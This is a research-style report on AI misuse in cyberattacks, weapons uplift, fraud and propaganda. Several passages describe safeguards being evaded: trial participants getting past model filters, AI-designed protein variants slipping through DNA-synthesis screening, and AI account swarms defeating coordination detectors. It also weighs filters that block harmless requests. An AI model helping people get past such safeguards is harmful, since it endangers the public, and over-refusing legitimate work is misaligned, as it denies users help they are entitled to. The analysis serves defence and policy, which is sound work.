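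Defenders had a head start because a group of researchers and security companies led by OpenAI worked on the problem for two months before the patches came out on 21 October. Governments then updated their systems overnight, and the FBI advised website owners to go offline if they could not update immediately (ABC News' *Rush is on to patch AI-discovered software vulnerability* (2026)). Some British and Japanese government services went offline.

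OpenAI said AI appeared to have found the flaws before any attacker did. But *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the first attempts to exploit them came on 17 October, four days before the patches. The attackers may have found the flaws themselves or heard about them from somebody preparing the fix. In the first five days after disclosure, CrowdSec's *PHP2Shell in the Wild* (2026) recorded attempts from 1,187 internet addresses but no mass exploitation, because no public exploit worked reliably on a standard installation. CrowdSec sells protection against such attacks, so it had little reason to play down the danger. By 27 October some attacks had succeeded, according to *CISA, security researchers confirm successful exploitation of PHP flaws* (Jones, 2026).

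This was a good result for websites that installed the patches, but servers running version 8.1 or earlier get no official fix (Censys' *PHP2Shell Exposure Tracker*). Their owners had lived with these flaws for years without much danger until AI showed that the flaws were exploitable.

Other projects are also finding many flaws. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs many of the world's servers, patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in one month. Richard Horne, who leads Britain's NCSC, cited this as evidence that AI helps people find and fix flaws faster than ever. The British government's Project DROMOS uses advanced AI to look for weaknesses in the government's own networks. After a four-week pilot, officials extended it to live systems,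 where it found hundreds of potential problems, some critical.

These totals are hard to interpret. A thousand Linux patches in a month could mean that defenders are working through a limited stock of old flaws, or that the stock is much larger than expected. The DROMOS figure covers "potential" issues, so the number that engineers confirmed and fixed would be more informative.

Attackers keep their discoveries secret, so nobody can count them in the same way. The criminals behind the AI-built zero-day exploit that Google reported in May made mistakes that probably stopped it from working properly, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

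*AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Google's threat researchers also compared disclosed flaws with exploited ones. Monthly disclosures rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August. Attackers exploited about 18 flaws a month in the first eight months of 2026, up from 10.5 a month in 2025. Within those monthly totals, zero-days rose from eight to 11 and n-days from about 2.5 to about seven. Google suggests that attackers may be using AI to turn patches into exploits, as the exploit_agent framework did. If so, some of the defenders' discoveries are helping attackers, as in the last column of the table.

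Hacktron AI, an autonomous research agent, discovered a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. One group of attackers was exploiting it within four days of disclosure, and five more were doing so within a week. Google still describes confirmed attacks through AI-discovered flaws as an early indicator, not an established trend. It also found that half of the flaws it considered likely AI discoveries let an attacker run code remotely, compared with 26% of other flaws. The difference is probably in large part because researchers point their agents at critical systems.

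### The patch race

Once a vendor publishes a patch, owners need to install it before somebody builds an exploit. Suppose owners patch half the vulnerable machines in the first 30 days, half the rest in the next 30 days, and so on. After t days, the share still open to attack is 2^(−t/30). An exploit that arrives on day 30 works on 50% of the machines, compared with about 98% if it arrives on day 1.

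The faster attacker reaches nearly twice as many machines as the slower one, without a better exploit. The additional victims are mostly owners who patch within a few weeks, which used to be fast enough. Owners who take a year to install a patch are exposed to both attackers.

Real organisations are slower than in this example. Poireault reports that the credit-rating company Moody's found a median patching time of 87 days for flaws that attackers were known to be exploiting, and 107 days for other flaws. The data are from February 2026, and the times may have changed since. If patching follows the same curve with a half-life of 87 days, 79% of machines are still unpatched on day 30.

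Attackers often need only a few days to exploit a newly disclosed flaw. The security company Rapid7 found an average of three days between the disclosure of a severe flaw and its exploitation in the third quarter of 2026, and 71% of the exploitation it tracked began within a week of disclosure (Pogorelec (2026), in *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*). Attackers could use 34 of the 43 newly exploited flaws without a login or a mistake by a user. Owners would have to patch half of the remaining vulnerable machines every 22 hours to leave only 10% unpatched after three days.

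Data in *The vulnerability that gets you is nine months old* (Heaton, 2026) seem to give a very different answer. Among 1,656 flaws in CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities, the median time between publication and confirmed exploitation was 272 days, and for 47% of them it was more than a year. But Heaton used the whole catalogue, while Rapid7 looked at severe flaws that attackers had started using in one quarter. Confirmation can also come long after the first attack, which would make Heaton's gaps too long.

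Both figures are useful to a water utility, which has to patch a few flaws within days and can't neglect old ones, because attackers still use them. Neither figure measures the chance that attackers will exploit a newly disclosed flaw, since both exclude the great majority of flaws, for which there is no observed exploitation.

On 1 December the NCSC told organisations to patch within hours and to connect fewer systems to the internet. Two AI models had just solved the AI Security Institute's hardest hacking test, which contained no deliberately planted flaws (KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*).

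### Two opinions from the NCSC

In their June 2026 alert, the intelligence agencies of the five allied countries known as the Five Eyes also warned that AI would fundamentally transform both cyber attack and defence. "The timeline is not years, it is months," they wrote. They did not say which side would benefit more, and the NCSC has since published two answers that seem to conflict.

Its annual report in November said the "structural advantage will remain with defenders", because they own or operate the systems under attack. They can monitor these systems, change them and decide what counts as acceptable behaviour. The report added that defenders could lose this advantage without investment and careful adoption of AI.

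Two months earlier, Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, had argued that defenders "simply cannot put AI to work in the same way attackers can". Martin (2026) summarises his reasons in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. An exploit either works or doesn't, so an attacker's agent gets a clear signal of success, and automated tools are good at tasks with such signals. Defenders often have no such signal. A failed attack also does the attacker little harm, while a bad patch or firewall rule can shut down the business it was meant to protect. A person therefore has to weigh each defensive action and take responsibility for it.

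Both opinions can be right, because the annual report describes defenders' control over their systems, while Chismon describes how much work they can safely leave to AI at present. The water utility can disconnect its pump controllers from the internet and block commands its engineers never use, and an attacker has no comparable power over the utility's network. But if the utility lets an agent install patches at night without supervision, a faulty patch could stop the pumps, whereas an attacker's agent that fails can try again.

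The opposing views are also easier to reconcile if attackers benefit first and defenders later. Chismon thinks agentic defence will take time and research, and wants organisations to start with low-risk jobs such as summarising intelligence for human analysts. deSouza (2026), a Google Cloud executive, predicts in the post *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever* that AI will eventually make code harder to exploit than ever, but calls the transition "a critical window of risk". Garfinkel and Dafoe's curve also favours attackers at first and defenders later.

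The NCSC's argument is weaker for organisations that cannot modify their own equipment. A small utility may depend on a manufacturer for every update, or have nobody who understands the controllers. Attackers could keep their advantage over such organisations until the organisations replace the equipment.

In the third quarter, attackers had not yet made full use of their opportunity. AI played an operational part in only 8% of the threat reports that Rapid7 tracked. Its intelligence chief, Christiaan Beek, said that discovery had exploded but exploitation had not, and that companies were confusing the two. In early November, British officials also said they had not seen exploitation rise in line with discovery. Later that month, the NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks, so the rise in exploitation may only have been delayed.

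### Data that would settle the question

Researchers could estimate how close defenders are to finding every flaw in a program by having two teams search it independently. Suppose one team finds 50 flaws and the other finds 40, with 20 on both lists. The first team found half of the second team's flaws, which suggests that it found about half of all the flaws and that the program contains about 100. The teams would need to use different AI models, because similar models would find many of the same flaws and make the estimate too low.

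Investigators could also compare the flaws defenders have found with zero-days recovered from attackers' servers. A large overlap would mean that defenders' searches remove many of the flaws attackers rely on. If better models found fewer flaws each quarter in unchanged parts of the Linux kernel, the worst would probably be over for defenders, at least for that code.

The most useful measure of the race between patching and exploitation would be the share of machines still unpatched when a flaw's first working exploit appears. Researchers cannot calculate this from published averages for patching and exploitation, because those averages come from different sets of flaws. They would have to measure the share for each flaw, count the victims, and report small utilities and hospitals separately from large companies. If large companies cut their share of unpatched machines from 90% to 20% while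 small utilities stayed at 95%, the overall average could improve even as the utilities became easier targets.

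## Whether AI helps people make biological and chemical weapons

Making a biological or chemical weapon is slower than attacking a computer, where an AI agent can retry a failed exploit within seconds. A person making such a weapon has to handle living organisms or poisonous substances, may wait days for a result, and often cannot tell why an attempt failed. Researchers disagree about how much good advice from AI helps people overcome these difficulties.

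Some think that most would-be attackers mainly lack information. The relevant facts are scattered through specialist papers, and a chatbot can collect them, explain them and answer questions. Others think that hands-on skill, materials and organisation matter more. They stress tacit knowledge, which people gain through practice, such as the ability to recognise at a glance that the cells in a dish are unhealthy. If they are right, a model could be of little use to a beginner even if it answered virology questions better than any professor.

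### What stopped Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo, the cult behind the Tokyo subway attack, had money, laboratories and members with scientific training. In the early 1990s it tried several times to attack people with biological weapons, but caused no known deaths. Its chemical attack on the subway killed 13 people and injured thousands.

People who emphasise skill and organisation point out that the cult's scientists could read the published literature and still failed with biology. Others reply that the scientists also lacked information, since an experienced specialist might have spotted some of their mistakes. The cult could not safely consult an outsider, whereas a group today could describe its problem to a chatbot. A single case cannot settle whether missing skill and organisation or missing information mattered more, but it suggests that money and university degrees are not enough to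 make a biological weapon. It also suggests that chemical weapons are easier to make, although they cannot spread from person to person like a contagious pathogen.

### How small improvements multiply

Suppose a plot has five steps, all of which must succeed, and a group has a 20% chance at each. Its chance of completing all five is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%. AI could raise that chance by making one step much easier or by making every step a little easier:

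| | Chance that one group succeeds | Chance that at least one of 100 groups succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Every step at 20% | 0.03% | 3% |
| One step raised to 80% | 0.13% | 12% |
| All five steps raised to 40% | 1% | 64% |

Sceptics can point to the second row, where a model gives excellent instructions for one step but leaves the other four as hard as before. Even perfect help with that step could only multiply the overall chance of success by five. People who are more worried can cite the third row, where the overall chance is 32 times what it was even though every step still fails more often than it succeeds.

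The table assumes that the steps are independent and that each group tries once. Real groups that do well at one step will often do well at the next, and they can try again, so both assumptions probably make the totals too low. Because the probabilities multiply, defenders can lower the total by making any one step harder. If a new barrier cut one of the 40% steps to 4%, the 1% in the last row would fall to 0.1%.

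### Experts, novices and the virology test

The Virology Capabilities Test, published in 2025, covers laboratory methods and troubleshooting but leaves out explicitly hazardous material, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Each question lists several statements, and the person or model must select all the correct ones. With five statements there are 32 combinations, so a random guess is right about 3% of the time.

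METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, notes that OpenAI's o3 model did better than 94% of expert virologists on questions in their own specialties. But a model that answers questions well will not necessarily help a beginner, who may not know what to ask or which answers to believe.

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Zhang, Knight and colleagues from the data company Scale AI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested whether AI helps novices with computer-based biology tasks. They recruited 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments. Ten had backgrounds such as English or philosophy and answered written questions, alternating between working with and without AI. The other 47 could program and worked on longer tasks, each with or without AI. Some tasks allowed up to 13 hours, and participants using AI could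 consult several models.

AI raised the novices' average accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. The headline figure of 4.16 times is a ratio of odds, so it slightly overstates the change in accuracy. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1% without AI and 27.7% with it, while experts scored 22.2%. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not use AI. The models alone often scored higher than the novices using them.

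One result fits the view that AI helps people mainly by finding information for them. In a long virology task, the organisers gave every participant the key scientific paper, and the group with AI did no better than the group without it. Zhang and colleagues suggest that providing the paper turned a search task into a reading task, though they also left out part of the instructions by mistake, and some models refused to help.

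### Eight weeks in a laboratory

The best evidence on physical work comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), a randomised trial by Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts. The trial gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory in the summer of 2025. Half could use the internet but not AI. The others could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology.

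The participants worked alone on five tasks that together resembled making a virus, and they used a harmless virus. The organisers gave them goals but no instructions, and assessors did not know who had used AI. The main measure was how many people completed all three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI completed them (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

The trial was too small to establish that AI does not help novices, although its result is often taken to show this. Its designers expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish. So few finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing.

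Other measures favoured AI slightly. In the task of keeping cells alive, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. In an unplanned analysis that pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

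A gain of 1.4 at each of five independent steps would multiply the overall chance by more than five. The same crude calculation gives a fifth of the original chance at the low end of the range and more than 120 times it at the high end. The trial is therefore consistent with both sides of the argument. It also did not test whether AI helps people get materials, set up a laboratory or join the tasks into one project.

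Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has reported a larger effect on planning. Non-experts with AI were almost five times as likely to write feasible plans for recreating a virus as people with only the internet, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. The institute also found that novices using AI could succeed at hard laboratory tasks, but this is evidence of uplift only if similar people fail without it.

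### Why good scores did not produce good laboratory work

Hong and colleagues suggest that beginners cannot take full advantage of a model that answers experts' questions well. An expert asks precise questions and notices wrong answers. In Hong and colleagues' trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture to a model, and both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, perhaps because watching somebody work teaches technique better than text.

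But the models also gave bad advice. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) describes how SecureBio and the research organisation RAND reviewed the AI group's conversations and laboratory notebooks. In one task, participants had to choose the right components on a computer before doing any work by hand. The original analysis counted 56 people as choosing correctly, but only 12 of them finished the task, so hands-on skill seemed to be the main obstacle. The notebooks showed that many of the 56 had requested the right components along with wrong ones, and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had a combination and a method that could have worked.

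The success rate at the manual stage was therefore as high as 41% (12 of 29), compared with 21% by the earlier count. The people who chose well may also have been better with their hands, so correct advice might not have helped the others as much. Still, the higher rate weakens the claim that inexperience held the novices back. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) go further in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, arguing that the simplest kinds of misuse require only basic laboratory skills, in which case inexperience would do little to prevent them.

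Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer made several of these mistakes and handled badly worded questions better. They expect that trials with newer models could find more uplift. That is a reason to repeat the experiment, but better advice on one computer-based choice does not show that the success rate after eight weeks in a laboratory would be higher.

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the evidence, suggests that people with some training may gain more from AI than complete beginners because they can ask better questions and check the answers. Active Site found no sign that prior biology experience changed the effect of AI, but nearly all its participants were novices, so it could hardly test this. In September 2026, Anthropic reported five cases in which scientists had used Claude for research with possible uses in weapons (Gounder, *Anthropic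 report*, 2026). These scientists already had training, so a trial with novices would show little about how much AI helps people like them.

### Developers' own trials

AI companies also run uplift trials before releasing a model, and publish the results in a document called a system card. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists several from Anthropic. Neither a 2024 trial with 30 experts nor a 2025 laboratory trial with eight people found significant uplift. Another trial found uplift ratios of 1.70 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 2.53 for the stronger Opus 4.

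Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) reported a virology trial in which people without AI averaged 0.27 out of 1 and the best group with AI scored 0.68. People using Mythos Preview still averaged 4.3 "critical failures", down from 6.6 with an older model. If even one such failure could ruin a real project, a much higher score might not mean that success is much more likely.

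By September, Anthropic judged in its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 that the model could meaningfully help somebody with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic also thought, "with some uncertainty", that the model could not yet replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one.

In the company's November exercise with Mythos 5.2, teams had 16 hours to work on problems, including one about viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would have taken 15 working days, but they rated no report above 3 out of 10 for feasibility (results quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *Fable and Mythos 5.2*). The model was good at reviewing literature and analysing data, but poor at judging which technical details mattered. Of the 16 participants in the virus exercise, 13 thought they could not have finished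 in time without it. Such opinions are weak evidence, since in Active Site's trial the people who had AI came to think it helped less, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

These trials use newer models than Active Site did, but they mostly test planning and analysis, and the company is judging its own product. In a review of Anthropic's September decision, MCNAIR asked for independent risk assessments and larger trials with human participants.

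### AI tools that design proteins and molecules

A chatbot can explain an existing method to a beginner. A biological design tool might help an expert create something new, such as a protein with a chosen shape. Its output is a sequence or a structure, which is of little use to anyone who cannot make it. Bengio and colleagues report that 23% of the best-performing biological AI tools have high potential for misuse, and that most of those are fully open source. Of 375 tools surveyed, only 3% had any safeguards.

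Some developers of biological AI tools withhold parts of them, partly to prevent misuse. AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (October 2026) described a test of whether agents can reconstruct such tools from published information. If they can, a general-purpose model with no special biological training could give its user a design tool that the original developer had decided not to release.

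There are also AI design tools for chemistry. MIT Technology Review's *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (2026) recounts a well-known experiment in which researchers changed a drug-discovery program to search for toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. The program generated 40,000 in six hours. A list of molecules is still far from a weapon, because somebody has to make one of them and deliver it without being caught. There is much less evidence about uplift for chemical weapons than for biological ones. To assess Mythos Preview's chemical uplift, for example, Anthropic relied on two experts who probed the model.

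### The screening gap and its repair

A biological design usually has to become physical DNA before it can do harm, and many laboratories order it from specialist companies. *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders* therefore calls synthesis a key choke point. Screening software compares each order with known dangerous sequences and flags close matches for the company to check.

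An AI tool can change a protein's sequence while keeping its predicted structure much the same. Microsoft researchers and their partners tested whether biosecurity screening would catch such designs (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025, *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, *Science*). They generated more than 75,000 variants of hazardous proteins on a computer, and thousands passed the screening.

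The researchers told the screening providers before the public and helped the providers write a patch. GlobalSpec reported that the updated software caught 97% of the variants judged most dangerous. Nobody knows how many of the remaining 3% would work, because the team tested predictions and did not make the proteins.

This is a good example of defenders using AI to find and fix a flaw first, as people who favour stronger defences recommend. But the patch protects only companies that install it and act on the warnings, and the MIT study that Amodei cites suggests that many companies screen their orders poorly. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre said it will be harder in future to recognise a dangerous protein that has no known relative to compare it with.

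### Safeguards without proof of danger

In 2025, some developers added safeguards when they could not rule out that their models would help novices make these weapons. Like insurance, such safeguards can be worth paying for even if the model is probably harmless. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model has a 10% chance of giving real help, that this help would raise the yearly chance of a deliberate outbreak by 0.1 percentage points, and that an outbreak would cost $1 trillion. The expected loss is 0.1 × 0.001 × $1 trillion, or $100 million a year, so a filter that prevented half of it would be worth up to $50 million a year.

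Critics can object that this argument justifies almost anything, because nobody knows the figures. If the first probability were 1% and the second 0.01 percentage points, the expected loss would be only $1 million. Proving that a model could never help is also nearly impossible, so a developer that waits for proof will keep its restrictions forever. Mowshowitz, who agreed with Anthropic's decision on Mythos 5.2, complained that the company had not made clear what result would have crossed its next threshold.

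The safeguards also hinder honest users. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, it acknowledged that its cautious filters would sometimes block harmless requests. It now lets biomedical organisations apply for a less restricted version, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). This helps the organisations that get approval, but does less for a student or a small laboratory.

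Another criticism is that the safeguards have been too weak. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6% of the participants with AI showed no sign of difficulty getting past them. The models were from 2025, and the questions were about research with both legitimate and dangerous uses, so the figure does not show how today's filters handle an explicit request for a weapon. Zhang and colleagues argue that developers should have to either show that a model does not make dangerous biology meaningfully easier or give it much stronger safeguards.

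The insurance argument is reasonable for a contagious pathogen, because the possible loss is so large and filters are fairly cheap. It is weaker for chemical weapons, which harm fewer people. The argument would be more convincing if developers announced in advance which results would lead them to relax the safeguards as well as tighten them.

### A trial that could settle the matter

The most useful next step would be to repeat Active Site's trial with current models and many more people. If 6.6% of the internet group succeeded again, researchers would need at least 350 people in each group to have a 90% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. They could recruit fewer people if they gave participants more time, so that more of them finished.

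The trial should include both novices and people with a year or two of university biology. It should also have a third group using models with their normal safeguards on. Participants would carry out a whole project with a harmless organism, from planning to final product, and the organisers would record whether each failure came from bad advice, poor technique or giving up. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) note that such studies increasingly influence decisions about releasing models, which is a good reason to have somebody other than the developer run them.

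If the AI group finished several times as often as the others, it would be hard to argue that the need for hands-on skill protects society. If it did no better, even with accurate advice and enough participants to detect a modest gain, the case for restricting chatbots because of biological risks would be much weaker, at least for that generation of models.

Neither result would directly measure the risk of an attack, since no ethical trial can recruit people who want to kill or let participants look for dangerous materials. Authorised testers would have to check separately whether suppliers refuse suspicious orders. Forecasters surveyed for the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* thought the chance of a human-caused outbreak would be twice as high if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift. They evidently expected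 the other obstacles to stop many of the people AI had helped in the laboratory.

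## How AI changes fraud, impersonation and propaganda

Qiao and colleagues count both criminal misuse and damage to public information among the AI risks that have already caused considerable harm. Fraud and propaganda take no laboratory skill, and both are older than AI. By making lies easier to produce, AI may do little more than increase the scale of both. Ben Nimmo, an investigator at OpenAI, described the misuse his team had found by October 2025 as "new tools to do the same old job", as WPTV's *Evolution not revolution* reported.

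Cheap persuasion is more obviously useful for fraud than for swinging elections, because a scammer can make a living by deceiving one person in 10,000, while changing an election result usually requires changing thousands of votes.

### When rare victims become worth finding

AI can make a scam profitable without making it more convincing, because it lowers the cost of approaching each person. Suppose, with invented figures, that one in 10,000 people a swindler approaches ends up sending $2,000. Approaching a million people then brings in $200,000 from 100 victims. If a worker's time costs $1 per person, the campaign costs $1 million, so nobody runs it. If a chatbot does the talking for 2 cents per person, the campaign costs $20,000 and makes a profit of $180,000.

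By the same arithmetic, if phone companies and messaging services block 90% of the approaches, the fraudsters take in only $20,000 and make no profit.

The real saving may be smaller, because some criminals already pay almost nothing for labour. Cryptocurrency investment scams cost Americans $7.2 billion in 2025, according to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), and the gangs behind them, mostly in Southeast Asia, force trafficked people to do the work. AI still lets these gangs hold more conversations in better English. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes scam networks that used ChatGPT to make their messages more engaging and less obviously foreign. The FBI adds that scammers can quickly generate thousands of conversations that look different to each victim, which probably makes them harder to filter.

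### Fake colleagues and fake employees

Voice-cloning software learns a voice from a recording and can read any text in that voice. Face-replacement software tracks one person's expressions and draws another person's face making them. A language model can write messages and answer replies. In a fraud, the messages usually set up a plausible story, and the voice or video overcomes the victim's remaining doubts.

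In early 2024, an employee at the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering company, received a message about a secret transaction, apparently from the chief financial officer in Britain. The employee suspected phishing, but then joined a video call with people who looked and sounded like the financial officer and other colleagues, and afterwards made 15 transfers totalling HK$200 million (about $25 million). Hong Kong police said the fraudsters had prepared the videos in advance from public recordings. The fake colleagues gave orders and hardly interacted with the employee, so the fraud did not require fakes that could hold a conversation.

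Bengio and colleagues cite research in which listeners mistook AI-generated voices for real people 80% of the time, so training staff to spot fakes is unlikely to be enough. Requiring staff to phone the financial officer on a number the company already has would probably have stopped the Arup fraud, and it would still work if the fakes became perfect.

Impostors also use voice fakes in online job interviews. The FBI describes applicants whose lips do not match their words, or who cough without moving their mouths. It recorded almost $13 million in losses from employment scams involving AI in 2025, but the usual aim seems to be access to the employer's network, which an impostor who is hired gets without having to break in. The FBI also warned that year about North Korean IT workers, some of whom used stolen data to extort money.

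### What the official losses measure

The FBI counted AI-related complaints separately for the first time in 2025. It received 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million, out of about a million complaints and $20.9 billion in losses overall.

| Type of crime | All reported losses | Losses in complaints that mention AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | $8.6 billion | $632 million | 7.3% |
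| Business email compromise (posing as a boss or supplier to divert a payment) | $3.0 billion | $30 million | 1.0% |
| Fake technical support | $2.1 billion | $19 million | 0.9% |
| Romance scams and similar deceptions | $929 million | $19 million | 2.0% |
| All types | $20.9 billion | $893 million | 4.3% |

A complaint is counted as AI-related if it mentions AI. This method probably misses many cases, since someone who receives a polished email cannot tell whether a model wrote it. The FBI thinks many victims of investment fraud do not realise how far AI was involved. The method can also count frauds committed without AI. For example, someone tricked into buying shares in a fake AI company will mention AI in their complaint.

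The figures also don't show how much people would have lost without AI. Total reported losses rose by about $4.3 billion in 2025. Even if AI caused every loss in the complaints that mention it, those losses would explain only about a fifth of the rise. AI could have caused much more of the rise through cases nobody recognised as involving AI, but the FBI has no earlier count for comparison.

Financial loss is a poor measure of the harm from some of these crimes. The FBI received more than 75,000 reports of sextortion, in which a blackmailer threatens to publish sexual pictures of the victim. People under 20 made 11,316 of these reports, with an average loss of about $115. The FBI does not report how many of the pictures were fake. With an image generator, a blackmailer no longer needs a real picture, so a teenager who has never sent one can still become a victim. In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues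 judged the marginal risk from AI-generated sexual images to be considerable.

### How well AI persuades

Researchers have measured AI's ability to change political opinions much more carefully than its ability to trick people into payments. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, later published in *Science*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, chatted for about nine minutes with a model that argued for a set position, and rated the statement again. The researchers compared these final ratings with those of a control group that had no such conversation.

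The average effect was 9.4 points, as if average support had risen from 50 to 59.4. This is not the percentage of people who switched sides. With the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions, the estimated effect was 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who had disagreed at first.

Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point to AI's persuasive effect, although many people fear that AI will persuade by exploiting personal data. Giving people lots of facts, or apparent facts, worked better. Models instructed to provide information had an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models simply told to be persuasive. But about 30% of the claims in the most persuasive combinations were inaccurate, compared with an average of 16%. The falsehoods may have been only a by-product, because telling one model to invent information did not make it more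 persuasive.

The experiment also suggests that limiting access to the strongest models may not prevent misuse. The researchers took a small open-weight model and trained a second model to choose the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies at each turn. This raised the small model's effect from about six points to nine, matching a version of OpenAI's far larger GPT-4o. Anyone with modest resources could do something similar without a developer's permission.

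Newer models have also been more persuasive than skilled people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared them with 56 elite debaters, who had chosen the issues and prepared for about eight hours. AI's persuasive effect was 4.6 points larger. Its advantage came from speed and volume. When the researchers limited it to human typing speed and message length, it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. In a separate test with real money, AI raised charity donations by about 21 pence per person out of a £1 bonus, compared with about 7 pence for professional fundraisers.

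When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable.

### Getting anyone to listen

Sceptics argue that people's attention limits propaganda far more than its supply does. Suppose a campaign gets 1% of voters into a conversation that moves each of them by 12.9 points. Average opinion across the electorate moves by about 0.13 points, and only 0.02 points of that shift remain some months later. To have more influence, the campaign mainly needs more people to take part, and few will spend a quarter of an hour arguing about policy with a chatbot unless somebody pays them. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge this problem and note that messages vary much more in how many people see them than in how persuasive they are.

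The best-known example from before generative AI supports the sceptics. In 2016 Russia's Internet Research Agency ran fake American accounts on Twitter. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) reports that just 1% of users saw 70% of the agency's content, and that researchers found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes nine influence operations that used Claude, most of which attracted little or no genuine engagement. A French advertising agency, for example, ran about 70 fake news sites and published at least 8,913 articles in some 20 languages, but hardly anyone seems to have reacted to them. The agency would rewrite the same story with opposite political slants for different audiences, apparently depending on who was paying.

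The operations that reached the most people used AI to save staff time and relied on radio and television stations that already had an audience. In the Central African Republic, a Russian-speaking operator used Claude to produce scripts and posts for a radio station that broadcast pro-Russian material daily. Staff and contractors working for Russian state media also used Claude to write articles, captions and scripts, at least one of which went on air.

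OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a more elaborate attempt to appear credible. The operators used ChatGPT to write posts promoting a supposed research institute with an index of national "sovereignty" that flattered Russia. But of 36 articles that OpenAI checked on the institute's site, 34 were copied from other people's work. Most of the social media posts got few views, although related Telegram channels typically had 10,000 to 20,000 followers.

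These cases may make propaganda look less effective than it is. AI companies often find an operation before it has built an audience and, as with hacking, they only know about their own users who get caught. Anthropic also can't track the material once it leaves Claude, so it has to rely on public posts and other companies' data to estimate how far it spread.

### The evidence from elections

Anthropic found a man in Bangladesh who had used 29 Claude accounts to make fake news supporting the Awami League, which lost power in 2024 and could not stand in the February 2026 general election. His software produced batches of 15 headlines and three invented stories for videos aimed at rural supporters with limited literacy. He wrote that "no one knows the news is fake". Anthropic found matching videos on several channels but no evidence that they reached a wider audience. It did not estimate any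 effect on voters, which would have been hard to find in the election results because the party was not on the ballot.

Other operators have been preparing for later votes. A Turkish company built a platform for Malaysia that combined census data and millions of voter records with about 1,000 fake accounts, covering all 222 parliamentary constituencies. In Kenya, somebody produced batches of 50 posts attacking the opposition ahead of the 2027 election. Anthropic found no sign that either operation reached real communities, so these cases are evidence that people will pay for election manipulation, but not that it wins votes.

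### Why AI might also solve the audience problem

The main reply to the sceptics is that AI could help distribute propaganda as well as write it. Schroeder and colleagues warn of "swarms" of AI-controlled accounts that remember past conversations, keep consistent identities, and work towards a common goal while each says something different. They would adapt to people's reactions and need little supervision. They could spend months becoming trusted members of a local group before mentioning politics.

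A swarm of AI-run accounts might influence people by making an opinion seem widely held, even if it wins no arguments. If one operator uses 200 accounts to oppose a new hospital in a town's discussion group, readers may take them for 200 independent opinions and think that most of their neighbours oppose it too. Schroeder and colleagues argue that this could happen under certain conditions, but do not claim to have observed it.

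Today's networks are often much cruder. The French agency's sites were detectable because they published nearly identical articles within three minutes of each other. A good swarm would vary its wording and timing and so defeat detectors that look for such patterns. Schroeder and colleagues want platforms to monitor continuously for subtler signs of coordination and to let outsiders audit the results. Nobody would have to rule on which opinions are true. But fake accounts can increase the activity that platforms sell to advertisers, so the companies may not try very hard unless the law requires it.

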